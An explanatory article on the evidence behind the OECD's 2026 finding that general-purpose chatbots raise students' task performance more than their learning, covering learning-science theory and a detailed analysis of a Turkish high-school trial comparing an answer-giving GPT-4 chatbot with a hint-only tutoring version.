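# The evidence behind the OECD's January 2026 finding that AI chatbots improve students' work more than their learning

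## What the OECD said, and how it separated a finished task from learning

The *OECD Digital Education Outlook 2026* is a report on generative AI in schools and universities. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code on request, and most students use it through a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which published the report, is an intergovernmental organisation that compares education systems and advises governments on them. On the report's web page, the OECD (2026) stated its main finding about students, which is that those with a general-purpose chatbot produce better work than their peers, but this advantage "disappears – and sometimes reverses" in exams they sit without it. The OECD added that AI tools with a deliberate teaching purpose tend to have better effects on learning.

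Students began using chatbots before their schools had decided what to do about them. The OECD cites a national survey of about 16,000 Estonian students, in which 90% of those in upper secondary school said they used AI tools for their studies in 2024. Students most often said they did so to get better scores, make work easier and save time. In another survey, of 7,000 young people aged 12 to 17 in seven European countries, 31% said they used AI outside school to get complete solutions to tasks.

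The OECD presented the report in Paris on 19 January 2026, according to the Spanish Ministry of Education's *Presentación oficial del informe Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026). The report has 13 chapters by different authors, and the wording of the main finding varies from one part to another. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, signed the editorial. Stéphan Vincent-Lancrin, who edited the volume, and Quentin Vidal, both OECD staff, wrote chapter 1, the overview. Dragan Gašević of Monash University and Lixiang Yan of Tsinghua University wrote chapter 2, on skills and assessment.

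Both chapters review published studies and include no new experiments. Gašević co-wrote some of the reviewed work, including a trial on peer feedback and an experiment on how students seek help. This is common when specialists review their own field, but it is still a reason to consult the original studies.

### Performance and learning

The OECD report's central distinction is between the quality of students' work and their learning. In chapter 1, Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal write that generative AI may improve "the apparent quality of student work" without improving students' actual learning, which they explain as "knowledge and skill acquisition". Student work includes essays, solved equations and working computer programs, while learning concerns what the same student could do a week later without AI.

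Gašević and Yan use stricter definitions. Performance is what an observer sees while someone carries out a task, and learning is an enduring change in knowledge and skills, which a person demonstrates through retention and transfer. Retention is what a student still knows days or more later, and transfer is the use of that knowledge on a new kind of problem. A pupil who has practised percentages shows retention by solving similar exercises three weeks later, and transfer by working out the interest on a loan when none of the exercises mentioned loans. Gašević and Yan take the definition of learning from a 2015 paper by Soderstrom and Bjork, so it is older than ChatGPT and applies to any kind of help.

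Chapter 2 also contains a diagram of the idea. The horizontal axis is performance, meaning how far people use AI to carry out tasks and produce good output. The vertical axis is learning, meaning the growth of a person's own skill. Both dimensions come from a 2025 paper by Yan, Greiff and colleagues. One curve is labelled "desirable" and the other "undesirable". On the undesirable curve, task performance does not correlate with learning, so a student can perform better without learning more. Gašević and Yan plot no data on the diagram, so it is best read as showing what could happen.

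The OECD calls the undesirable case the "mirage of false mastery", in which good AI-assisted output "conceals underlying weaknesses in human skill". The phrase spread to news coverage, including the Irish broadcaster RTÉ's *Warning over uncritical AI use in education*. It covers two claims that are easy to confuse. The weaker claim is that assisted work overstates what a student can do alone. This can be true even of a student who has learned exactly as much as classmates without AI, because the chatbot makes the essay better than the student could. The stronger claim is that the student has learned less than those classmates because of the chatbot. Evidence for the weaker claim does not establish the stronger one, which is the only one that gives a school reason to fear that chatbots do harm.

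### Whose words are they?

The executive summary of the OECD report describes "a misalignment between task performance and genuine learning". An OECD blog post from January 2026 says students may finish faster and get better immediate results, "but their understanding may be less deeply consolidated". In May, Vincent-Lancrin (2026), in *Using Generative AI in Education*, told an audience in Hong Kong, "Doing a task with GenAI isn't the same as learning from it". Readers may also see the finding described as a contrast between a "well-completed task" and "real understanding". Neither phrase appears in the report's editorial, executive summary or first two chapters, and the closest official wording is in the blog post.

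So the contrast is a fair paraphrase, most likely from the press or a translation. Journalists were rewording the finding within a day. A story by the German news agency dpa, published on 20 January in The Sunday Guardian's *Better results, less learning* (2026), used "discrepancy" where the OECD had used "misalignment". Tremolada's *Ai goes into the classroom and makes maths grades soar*, machine-translated from Italian, gave the OECD's message as "doing better does not mean learning more". There is a small risk that readers will take the word "understanding" to mean that researchers measured depth of comprehension, when a typical measure was a score on a short test.

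The OECD stated the finding more strongly in some places than in others. On its web page, it says that general-purpose tools "do not necessarily lead to learning gains", but a few lines earlier it says that handing tasks to AI without teaching guidance brings "no real learning gains". In its blog post, it says that exam performance "got worse" in several studies, leaving out the "sometimes" it used on the web page. In the United States, GovTech ran the dpa story under a still stronger headline, *OECD: Students Produce Better Work With AI, but Learn Less*. One sound experiment is enough to support "not necessarily", but "learn less" would need losses across many experiments.

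Cormann's editorial in the OECD report describes a trial in Turkish schools with two chatbots, an ordinary one and a tutoring version, and then says that students did 17% worse once they lost access. In chapter 1, this figure applies only to users of the ordinary chatbot. Atagün, in *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*, applied it generally to students who had used AI. Atagün also wrote that similar studies in Canada, France, Sweden and the Netherlands gave comparable results, but chapters 1 and 2 attribute no such result to any of those countries.

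### What must a study contain to show the gap?

Suppose a school wants to know whether a chatbot helps 60 pupils learn percentages. It draws lots to pick 30 pupils to practise with the chatbot, while the other 30 do the same exercises without it. This is a randomised controlled trial, an experiment in which chance decides who gets the treatment and who is in the comparison group. Drawing lots matters because pupils who choose to use a chatbot may differ from the rest in ability, interest or free time. The comparison group shows how much pupils learn from the exercises without the chatbot.

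The school then needs two scores from every pupil. Assisted performance is how well pupils do while AI help is available, here their marks on the exercises. An unassisted test measures what they can do without AI. Suppose the chatbot group averages 80 points on the exercises against 60 for the others, and then 48 against 55 on the test. The school would call the chatbot a success if it saw only the exercise marks, while the test alone would show that the chatbot group did worse but not that its higher exercise marks had hidden this.

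To compare this result with those of other schools, researchers convert it to an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread around the average. If the standard deviation on the test is 14 points, the effect size is (48 − 55) / 14 = −0.5. By the convention that Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal use in the OECD report, an effect below 0.2 is small and one between 0.2 and 0.6 is medium. The same seven points are also 13% of the comparison group's average. Because percentages and effect sizes express the same result on different scales, the percentages from the Turkish trial cannot be compared directly with effect sizes from other studies.

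A test on the day of practice measures what pupils can do alone at that moment, but not retention. If the questions resemble the exercises, it does not measure transfer either. Gašević and Yan therefore ask researchers for delayed tests and tests on new problems. They also object to studies that compare a loosely described "ChatGPT condition" with ordinary work and credit the outcome to the technology. A chatbot can give an answer, ask a question or correct a draft, and if pupils are free to use it in any of these ways, researchers cannot tell which use affected the result.

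### Two kinds of tool

The OECD's finding depends on a distinction between general-purpose chatbots and educational AI tools. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, answers any request and was not designed for teaching. An educational AI tool is a generative AI system that its developers have instructed or trained to teach. The OECD report's examples include Khanmigo, the tutoring chatbot of the non-profit Khan Academy. If a pupil asks for 15% of 80, a general-purpose chatbot will normally answer 12, while an educational tool might ask the pupil to find 10% first.

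A general-purpose chatbot and an educational one can run on the same model, as both chatbots in the Turkish trial did with GPT-4. Developers make an educational tool either by "finetuning" an existing model, which means partly retraining it on teaching material, or by "configuring" it, which means giving it standing instructions about how to respond. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal also discuss a case in between, where students use a general-purpose chatbot in a lesson that a teacher has planned around it. The OECD's positive finding covers this case too, so it is as much about how people use chatbots as about which ones they use.

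Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal say that tools labelled educational may also underperform. When Gašević and Yan wrote their chapter, they knew of no published study of how one such tool, Khanmigo, affects learning.

### The studies behind the claim

Going by the descriptions in chapters 1 and 2, only three of the studies that the OECD cites for its warning have all the parts of the percentages example. In the Turkish trial, Bastani and colleagues recorded practice results and then set a closed-book exam. Fan and colleagues scored essays that university students had revised with different kinds of help, and gave the students a knowledge test. Darvishi and colleagues looked at the quality of the feedback that students gave one another, first with an AI aid and then after it was taken away.

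Other studies provide less evidence about learning. Chen and colleagues recorded how students sought help from ChatGPT or a human expert, which is evidence about how students work. Kosmyna and colleagues asked people to quote from essays they had written within the past hour. This tests memory of a text, and someone could fail it and still have become a better writer. Stadler and colleagues judged the reasoning in the recommendations that students wrote at the end of a research task, so they measured the finished product. Abbas and colleagues found that ChatGPT use correlated with academic trouble among nearly 500 university students. They also found that students used ChatGPT more when workload and time pressure were high, so some of the trouble may have come before the ChatGPT use.

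According to the web page, the advantage disappears or reverses "in exams" in "several studies". Of the studies that the two chapters cite as evidence of missing or lost learning, only the Turkish trial ended in an exam in the ordinary sense.

The chapters rely on other studies for the other side of the finding, that AI use can accompany learning. Kestin and colleagues tested an AI tutor in a physics course, and De Simone and colleagues tested a chatbot in Nigerian schools. Wang and colleagues gave AI support to human tutors instead of pupils. Lehmann and colleagues studied programming students, as did Kosar and colleagues. Doshi and Hauser studied short stories.

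| Study | Setting | Claim the OECD supports with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | High school mathematics, Türkiye | Success in practice with AI does not guarantee learning |
| Fan and colleagues | Revising English essays, China | A better essay need not mean more knowledge |
| Chen and colleagues | Revising English essays, China | Some students skip the thinking that goes into asking for help |
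| Kosmyna and colleagues | Essay writing, United States | Thinking before using AI matters |
| Darvishi and colleagues | Peer feedback, about 1,600 students | Skills shown with AI may not last without it |
| Stadler and colleagues | Research task, chatbot or search engine | Less mental effort can come at the cost of reasoning |
| Lehmann and colleagues | Python programming | The effect depends on how students use the tool |
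| Kestin and colleagues | University physics, United States | A well-designed AI tutor can improve learning |
| De Simone and colleagues | After-school programme, Nigeria | A general-purpose chatbot can help under teachers' guidance |
| Wang and colleagues | Online tutoring, United States | AI can help less experienced tutors to teach |
| Kosar and colleagues | University programming, Slovenia | Redesigned coursework can protect learning |
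| Doshi and Hauser | Short stories, United Kingdom | AI ideas can improve creative work |

By the OECD's own distinction, Doshi and Hauser's experiment is evidence about performance, although Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal discuss it under the question of whether general-purpose tools can improve learning outcomes. Some participants received story ideas from AI, all of them wrote their own text, and human judges rated the stories. Participants did not then write a second story without AI ideas, so there was no unassisted test. Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal argue that the benefit cannot come from handing over the writing, since the participants did the writing themselves. But AI supplied some of the ideas, and creativity was one of the things the judges rated.

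### Reservations and recommendations

The OECD acknowledges that the research is thin. According to chapter 1 of its report, most current results come from "very short interventions" rather than continuous use over longer periods. The executive summary notes that some studies found gains in both output and learning, while others did not, particularly where the tool gave direct solutions. Gašević and Yan call the evidence on AI tutoring "mixed". For longer use there are surveys, such as PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. In the PISA results published in September 2026, daily chatbot use was associated with lower science scores (El Mostrador, *Conclusiones PISA 2025*, 2026), while pupils who used AI once or twice a week scored much like non-users (Hong, *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, 2026). The OECD warned that these links do not prove cause.

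Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal also write that the studies which agree with the Turkish trial have "less statistical power", and that the studies of educational tools often lack it too. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a real difference, and it falls with fewer participants. Chen and colleagues had 38 students, as Vincent-Lancrin told the Hong Kong audience, so only a large difference would stand out from chance. This matters because half of the OECD's finding is that learning did not improve. When a small study finds no significant difference in knowledge, the chatbot may have made no difference, or the study may have been too small to detect one.

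The same reservations apply to the OECD's positive claim, on its web page, that educational tools and chatbots used with a teaching purpose "tend to show sustained improvements in learning". "Sustained" is the least supported part of that claim, because the research consists mostly of very short interventions.

The OECD recommends that students build knowledge and skills first without generative AI, then with educational AI tools, and only then with general-purpose ones. It asks governments to encourage tools that developers create with teachers and test rigorously, to set rules on issues such as privacy, safety and bias, and to ensure all schools have the equipment and training they need. Of the studies in the table, only the one by Kosmyna and colleagues comes close to testing the recommended order. It used 20-minute essays to compare people who wrote alone before using a chatbot with people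 who did the reverse.

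## Theory: why help with a task can reduce what is learned from it

Psychologists observed a gap between practice scores and learning long before students had chatbots. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015), the review from which Gašević and Yan take their definition of learning, collected decades of experiments on verbal memory and physical skills. Some ways of practising raised scores during practice but lowered them on later tests, while others did the reverse. A teacher who compared one of each by watching students practise would therefore pick the method that led to lower scores later.

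The experiments on physical guidance are perhaps the closest to chatbot use. In a 1968 experiment, people learned to follow a moving target with a joystick, some with another person guiding their movements. The guided group did better in training and on early tests. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched. In another experiment, a harness improved cricketers' bowling technique in the short term but brought no lasting benefit over training without it. These results match the OECD's statement that the advantage of help disappears and sometimes reverses.

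### Rereading against recall

The reversal is clearest in an experiment on how to study a text. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, gave 180 undergraduates a short passage about either the sun or sea otters. One group read it repeatedly over four study periods. Another read it in a single period and then wrote down all they could remember, three times, without seeing the passage again or getting any feedback. Five minutes later, the rereaders recalled 83% of the passage and the self-testers 71%. A week later, the rereaders recalled 40% and the self-testers 61%. The rereaders had read the passage about 14 times, compared with between three and four times for the self-testers.

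The recall periods were longer than the reading periods, so the students who tested themselves spent more time on the task. But an earlier experiment by Roediger and Karpicke used equal periods of seven minutes and found the same reversal. Rereading produced higher scores after five minutes (81% to 75%), and recall produced higher scores after a week (56% to 42%).

Before the final test, students rated how well they would remember the passage in a week. The rereaders gave an average of 4.8 on a seven-point scale and the self-testers 4.0, but the rereaders remembered the least. This is a reason to give little weight to surveys in which students say a chatbot helped them learn.

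Soderstrom and Bjork explain such reversals with a theory that Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork published in 1992. It distinguishes how easily a memory comes to mind now (retrieval strength) from how firmly it is connected to other knowledge (storage strength). Performance during practice depends on retrieval strength, and lasting learning depends on storage strength. According to the theory, the more easily something comes to mind, the less further practice adds to its storage strength. Rereading a page just after finishing it therefore adds little, while recalling it after some forgetting adds more.

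The theory also explains why it helps to spread practice out. In one experiment, high school students studied French vocabulary either for 30 minutes in one day or for 10 minutes on each of three days. The two groups scored almost the same immediately afterwards, but a week later those who had spread out their study remembered more.

### What a complete answer takes away

Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder or slower but improve retention and transfer. One of them is generation, which means producing an answer instead of reading it. For example, people remember "cold" better if they see "hot" and have to supply the opposite than if they read "hot–cold". *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018) reports that a pooled analysis of 86 studies of generation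 found an average effect size of 0.40. Even wrong guesses can help. People who tried to guess the word paired with "whale" almost never said "mammal", but they remembered such pairs better than people who had only read them.

A pupil with mixed mathematics problems for homework has to work out what kind each one is, recall a method, carry it out and check the result. If she pastes a problem into a chatbot and copies the solution, she skips all four steps.

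Working out what kind of problem they face helps pupils learn. When every exercise on a page needs the same method, pupils know the method before they read the question. Rohrer and Taylor (2007), in *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning*, compared such pages with mixed ones, using problems about the volumes of four shapes. Students solved more practice problems when each page covered one shape, but a week later those who had practised on mixed pages did far better. In a later classroom experiment, pupils scored 72% on the kinds of problem they had practised in mixed order and 38% on those they had practised in blocks, according to The Learning Scientists' *Interleaving* (2021). If a chatbot tells pupils which method to use, mixed homework gives them no more practice at choosing one than homework on a single kind of problem.

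The pupil who copies also loses the recall practice that helped the self-testers, and she does not generate the steps herself. If the teacher set the problem to bring back a method from last month, she only reads the method instead of using it. Students who do not check their own work lose something else, because checking is how they find out what they do not know. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, argue that students hand over checking too, a habit that some researchers call metacognitive laziness.

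Students have an incentive to avoid these efforts. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (2025) cites a study in which students in active classes learned more than others but felt that they had learned less. A fluent answer from a chatbot gives students the opposite impression, that they have learned more than they have. Still, the argument from desirable difficulties applies only to effort that a student would otherwise have made. A chatbot replaces little of that effort if the student solves the problem first and then asks for a check, and none if the student would have left the problem blank.

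### Cognitive offloading

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, as people do when they write a shopping list. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, measured its downside with a copying task on a tablet. Participants rebuilt an arrangement of 12 pictures in a second window and could see only one window at a time. They could memorise several pictures at once or keep looking back, which is a form of offloading. For half of the 172 participants, the original arrangement took two seconds to open, which made looking back less attractive.

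Participants without the delay looked back more often and finished each arrangement faster (49 seconds against 55, excluding waiting time). On a surprise memory test, they placed 5.9 of the 12 pictures correctly, against 7.1 for those with the delay. Offloading therefore improved performance and reduced memory in the same people.

In their third experiment, Grinschgl and colleagues made some participants copy one picture at a time, so that they offloaded as much as possible. Those who did not expect a memory test placed only 1.8 pictures correctly. Those who knew about the test placed 4.2, close to the 4.7 and 5.2 of participants who had copied as they liked. They also took 45 seconds per arrangement, compared with 35 for those who did not expect a test. It seems people can offload and still remember if they mean to, but they give up the time they would have saved. Remembering where pictures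 go is much simpler than learning algebra, so this is limited evidence about schoolwork, but it suggests that a chatbot will do less harm to a pupil who is preparing for an exam than to one who only wants to finish.

### Why a beginner may need the solution

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, leads to nearly the opposite advice. It starts from the idea that working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about, can handle only a few new items at once. Chen and colleagues, who include Sweller, give the equation 2x + 5 = 3 as an example. A beginner has to keep a dozen or more symbols and relations in mind together, while an expert recognises the equation and its solution as one familiar item. They call the degree to which items must be considered together element interactivity. A long list of foreign words is hard to learn but has low element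 interactivity, because the learner can take one word at a time.

A beginner solving an equation alone tries one move after another to get closer to the answer. This search can fill working memory and leave no room for noticing the pattern of the solution. A worked solution, which shows every step, removes the need to search. Novices often learn more by studying such solutions than by solving problems unaided, a finding called the worked-example effect.

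There is good evidence for worked solutions in mathematics. Christina Barbieri of the University of Delaware and colleagues pooled 55 experiments in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (2023) and found that worked solutions produced better results than common alternatives such as practice problems, though some of the experiments did not show this advantage. According to the blog Learning and the Brain, the average effect size was 0.48, which is medium by the OECD's convention.

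The advantage depends on the learner's skill. Likourezos and Kalyuga describe an "expertise-reversal effect", in which solving problems becomes the better exercise as skill grows. In geometry experiments by Chen and colleagues, novices learned formulae better by generating them, but learned to use them in problems better from worked solutions. More advanced students, for whom both tasks were simple, did better by generating the answers themselves. In follow-up experiments these effects also appeared on delayed tests, so they were not just short-lived gains in performance.

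Chen and colleagues argue that this settles many of the conflicts between the two bodies of research. In their view, difficulties are desirable for simple material and undesirable for complex material. Soderstrom and Bjork partly agree, writing that a difficulty becomes undesirable when the learner cannot overcome it. But as Chen and colleagues point out, the idea of desirable difficulties includes no way to measure in advance how much difficulty is too much. Counting interacting elements is an attempt at such a measure, but the count depends on what the learner already knows. Researchers who estimate it only after seeing the results could explain almost any outcome.

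Other research challenges cognitive load theory directly. In experiments by Manu Kapur on "productive failure", groups of students who struggled with a problem before receiving instruction learned more than groups who had support from the start. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a position paper on university mathematics, calls the dispute unresolved but finds one point of agreement. A worked solution helps only if students explain the steps to themselves and then solve problems on their own, and failure is productive only if students did the struggling. On both views, students learn little from a finished solution unless they think it through.

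Scaffolding combines the two kinds of advice. The teacher gives learners support to do what they cannot yet do alone, then withdraws it as their competence grows. A teacher might begin with a complete worked solution, then leave out the last step, then most of the steps, and finally set the bare problem. *The worked-example effect* reports two experiments that added such fading examples to a computer tutor that already supported students as they solved problems. In the first, students reached similar skill and understanding in less time, and efficiency also improved in the second. A general-purpose chatbot does not normally withdraw its support, so a pupil can get a full solution to the twentieth equation as easily as to the first.

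### One equation and three kinds of help

Suppose three pupils have just begun to learn factorising and have to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The method is to find two numbers that multiply to 6 and add up to −5. These are −2 and −3, so the equation becomes (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, and x is 2 or 3.

Ana copies the answer from a chatbot. Ben asks for a worked solution, explains to himself why the numbers must add up to −5, and then tries a similar equation. Carla gets a hint like those GPT Tutor gave in the Turkish school trial: which two numbers multiply to 6 and add up to −5? A week later, all three take a test without AI. One question, x² − 7x + 10 = 0, tests retention. Another tests transfer by having them find the width of a garden that is 2 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 15 square metres.

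| Help during practice | Score in practice | Later test, if effort matters most | Later test for a novice, if working memory matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied answer | Highest | Lowest | Low |
| Worked solution, studied with care | High | Middling | Highest |
| Hint | Lower, with some errors | Highest, if the pupil can use the hint | Middling |
| No help | Lowest | High if the pupil succeeds, low if not | Low |

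Both theories predict that Ana will do well in practice and badly on the test. A trial in which students copy answers and do worse on a later test therefore supports the OECD's warning but doesn't show which theory is right. The theories differ on Ben and Carla, and so on how an educational AI tool should respond to a beginner. They largely agree about pupils who can already factorise, because cognitive load theory also predicts that these pupils learn more from solving problems than from reading solutions.

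How much a student learns from a hint also depends on what it reveals. Carla's hint reveals the method, so she only has to find two numbers. This keeps the load on her working memory low, but she gets no practice in recognising when to factorise, which the garden question requires.

### Observations that would separate the theories

The most direct test of cognitive load theory would be a trial that randomly assigns beginners and more advanced pupils to either worked solutions or hints. The theory predicts that beginners will learn more from the solutions and advanced pupils more from the hints. If beginners also learned more from hints, even on problems with many interacting parts, that would be evidence against the theory.

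A delayed test would provide further evidence. If effort matters most, students given worked solutions might do better than the others on a test the same day but worse a week later, as students who reread did. If working memory matters most, beginners given worked solutions should still be ahead a week later. A trial that tests students only on the day of practice could not distinguish these outcomes.

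Researchers would also need to know what pupils did with the solutions, which chat records would show only in part. They could require a randomly chosen half of the pupils to explain each solution before moving on, rather than compare pupils who chose to copy with those who did not. If the pupils who had to explain solutions then scored as well on the test as those who had practised without AI, the harm would come from not thinking the solutions through. If they still scored lower, the more likely cause would be seeing the solutions at all.

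## The Turkish school trial: better maths practice, worse exam results

In autumn 2023, researchers gave some classes at a large Turkish high school a chatbot that would solve maths problems for them. Other classes got a chatbot that gave hints but not solutions, and the rest practised with only books and notes. Later in the same session, all the students took an exam without AI.

The OECD's figures of 48%, 127% and 17% come from this trial. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, first reported it in July 2024. The journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper a year later under the title *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Guardrails are limits that developers place on a chatbot's replies, so the new title applies the warning only to chatbots without them. The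 OECD cites the 2024 version.

### The school and its classes

Nearly 1,000 students from about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part. The main analysis covers 839 of them: 320 in the control group, 242 who used the ordinary chatbot (GPT Base) and 277 who used the tutoring version (GPT Tutor). It leaves out students who did not complete a survey and those in honours classes. The school selects students for honours classes but assigns everyone else to classes at random.

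Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned whole classes to groups, and each class stayed in its group throughout. They assigned the classes with a computer program because they had 52 laptops and had to fit the sessions into the timetable. The school had already placed students in classes at random, so chance also decided which students got a chatbot.

Randomising whole classes gives less precise results than randomising the same number of students individually. Students in a class share a teacher and classmates, so one bad lesson can lower the whole class's grades. Bastani and colleagues accounted for this in their margins of error, which depend more on the number of classes (43) than on the number of students (839).

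The students were fairly privileged. Of them, 77% had two parents with college degrees and 62% had a private tutor. Their average grade in the previous year was 82 out of 100. The three groups were similar in these respects.

### A 90-minute session

Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. The teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied and solved an example on the board. Students then practised alone. The control group had textbooks and course notes but no devices, while the other two groups also had laptops that opened directly onto their chatbot. A teacher and a staff member watched to make sure nobody used other websites.

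After practice, all students put away their books and laptops and took an exam. For each exam problem, teachers had written a practice problem on the same concept. In one grade 11 session, students practised finding lines parallel or perpendicular to a given line. In the exam, they had to find the line that passes through (1, −2) and is perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. The given line has slope 1/2, so the perpendicular line has slope −2, and its equation is y = −2x.

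Practice and exam scores both counted towards students' final grades. This gave students a reason to try hard in the exam, but also to copy correct answers during practice. Graduate students from two Turkish universities marked the work, so that teachers' expectations of their own pupils would not affect the grades.

### How GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base

The two chatbots looked the same on screen and both ran on GPT-4. They differed in their prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the student writes anything. Students could not see these instructions.

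The prompt for GPT Base contained the current problem, asked GPT-4 to tutor the student through it, and told it to follow the student's instructions carefully, so a student who asked for the solution would normally get it. The tutoring instruction makes GPT Base slightly different from ordinary ChatGPT, but it seems to have had little effect on the replies.

The prompt for GPT Tutor was much longer. It instructed GPT-4 to ask students for their work so far before helping, to begin by giving as little information as possible, and never to give the full solution. If a student offered an answer, GPT-4 was to say whether it was correct and, if the student had reached it without guidance, ask for an explanation.

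Teachers supplied the solution to each problem, the mistakes they expected and advice on how to respond. One problem asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The prompt contained the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps leading to it. It also included advice to first ask students what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and a warning that some would read the slope as 2 instead of 2/3.

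GPT Tutor therefore differed from GPT Base in two ways. It had the correct solutions, and it did not give solutions to students. No group in the trial used a chatbot that had the correct solutions and gave them on request, so comparing the two chatbots cannot show which difference mattered.

### Grades in practice and in the exam

Bastani and colleagues converted grades to a scale from 0 to 1, and the table shows the results multiplied by 100. Each chatbot group's average is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the chatbot. The standard error shows how uncertain an estimate is, and the true effect usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

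| Stage and group | Average grade | Difference from control group, in points (standard error) | Relative change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, control | 28.4 | – | – | – |
| Practice, GPT Base | 42.1 | +13.7 (3.1) | +48% | 0.48 |
| Practice, GPT Tutor | 64.5 | +36.1 (3.2) | +127% | 1.26 |
| Exam, control | 32.1 | – | – | – |
| Exam, GPT Base | 26.7 | −5.4 (2.2) | −17% | −0.19 |
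| Exam, GPT Tutor | 31.7 | −0.4 (1.3) | −1% | −0.01 |

The OECD's percentages are relative changes, not percentage points. In the exam, GPT Base users scored 5.4 points lower than the control group, which is 17% of the control group's average of 32.1. The 127% figure must also be relative, because the scale ends at 100.

The percentages look large partly because the control group's grades were low on these difficult problems, some of which came from university entrance exams. In a class that averaged 80, a loss of 5.4 points would be only 7%. The effect size does not depend on the average in this way. For the exam loss it is −0.19, just inside the range the OECD report calls small. The effect sizes for both practice gains are much larger.

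The size of the loss is also uncertain. Two standard errors on either side of the estimate give a range of about 1 to 10 points, or 3% to 30% of the control group's average. The estimate also depends on the method of analysis. Before the trial, Bastani and colleagues registered a plan to compare the groups' averages directly, and that comparison shows a loss of 3.5 points, or 11%. The 17% comes from a later analysis that adjusts for students' previous grades, their teacher, the grader and other factors.

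Adjusting makes sense because it removes some of the differences that arise by chance, but the estimated loss depends on the choice of adjustments. When Bastani and colleagues also accounted for family background, tutoring and study habits, the loss was 4.1 points. When they included students who had not completed the survey, it was 6.9. The loss is statistically significant in all these versions, so the finding that GPT Base lowered exam grades is more reliable than the exact figure of 17%.

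Practical problems do not explain the result. Five class sessions went ahead without the planned chatbot, for example because the laptops arrived late, but excluding those sessions hardly changes the estimates. Absence rates were similar across the groups. GPT Tutor users did better in the exam than GPT Base users even though both groups had laptops, which suggests that distraction by the laptops was not the cause.

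For GPT Tutor, the range is from about 3 points below the control group to 2 points above it. This is more informative than the null results of very small studies because it rules out all but small effects in either direction. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice grades, but students who used it solved similar problems alone about as well as those who had practised from a book.

Both chatbots narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice. With GPT Base, students with below-average previous grades gained more than the others. This effect did not carry over to the exam. Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign that the loss in exam performance depended on previous grades, private tutoring or hours of study.

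### What students asked for

Bastani and colleagues propose that GPT Base users did worse because they used it as a "crutch", taking answers from it instead of working through the problems. The main evidence is what students typed. The researchers used software to group the first messages students sent on each problem, then labelled the groups by hand.

Between the first and fourth sessions, the share of first messages to GPT Base that repeated the text of the question fell from 38% to 26%, while the share that asked for the answer rose from 29% to 36%. The chatbot already had the question, so students had little reason to repeat it except to get a solution. Only 8% to 15% of first messages asked for help, and these included requests such as "can u solve this question".

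GPT Tutor users began in a similar way, with 31% repeating the question in the first session. By the fourth session, only 13% of first messages repeated the question, while 24% contained an attempted answer and 22% asked for help in working out the solution. Students had presumably noticed that the chatbot did not give them the answer when they asked for it. GPT Base users averaged 15.5 minutes with the chatbot, and GPT Tutor users spent about two minutes longer and sent more messages.

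In PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said that students "tend to use standard generative AI tools as an answer machine". The messages fit this description, but they do not show what students did with the answers, and some may have read a solution closely before writing it down. The researchers also did not randomly assign some students to copy solutions and others to study them, so the link between copying and lower exam grades is a plausible inference.

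### Did wrong answers cause the loss?

GPT-4 often got these problems wrong. Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It gave the right answer 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its replies, and used a right method but miscalculated in 8%.

Students may therefore have done worse because the chatbot taught them wrong methods. To check, Bastani and colleagues compared problems that GPT-4 usually solved with problems that it usually got wrong. They estimate that on practice problems where GPT-4 always used a wrong method, GPT Base users scored about 9 points lower than the control group. Miscalculations lowered practice grades about as much as wrong methods did. The researchers take this as a further sign of copying, since high school students who read a solution should notice an arithmetic error more easily than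 a wrong method. But a student might follow the method and still trust the chatbot's arithmetic.

GPT Base users did not do statistically significantly worse on an exam problem when GPT-4 had used a wrong method on the matching practice problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that copying did more harm than misinformation. This is the more likely explanation, but the margin of error is wide enough that wrong methods may have done some harm, and there is weak evidence that miscalculations lowered exam grades.

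Their estimates can be used for a rough calculation of what would have happened if GPT-4 had made no mistakes:

| Result with GPT Base, compared with the control group | GPT-4 as it was in 2023 | GPT-4 without mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Practice grade | +14 points | +36 points |
| Exam grade | −5.4 points | −3.5 points |

By this calculation, GPT Base's mistakes account for about a third of the exam loss, and copying or some other cause accounts for the rest. The remaining loss of 3.5 points has a standard error of 2.7, so GPT Base might have done no harm if it had made no mistakes. The practice result is more certain. Without mistakes, GPT Base would have raised practice grades about as much as GPT Tutor did, so most of the difference between the 48% and 127% gains seems to come from GPT Tutor having the correct solutions rather than from better teaching.

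The chatbots of 2026 would solve nearly all of these problems. If students used one as they used GPT Base, their practice grades would probably more than double, while their exam grades would stay the same or fall. The gap between how well they did with the chatbot and without it would then be wider than in 2023, even if the chatbot harmed their learning less.

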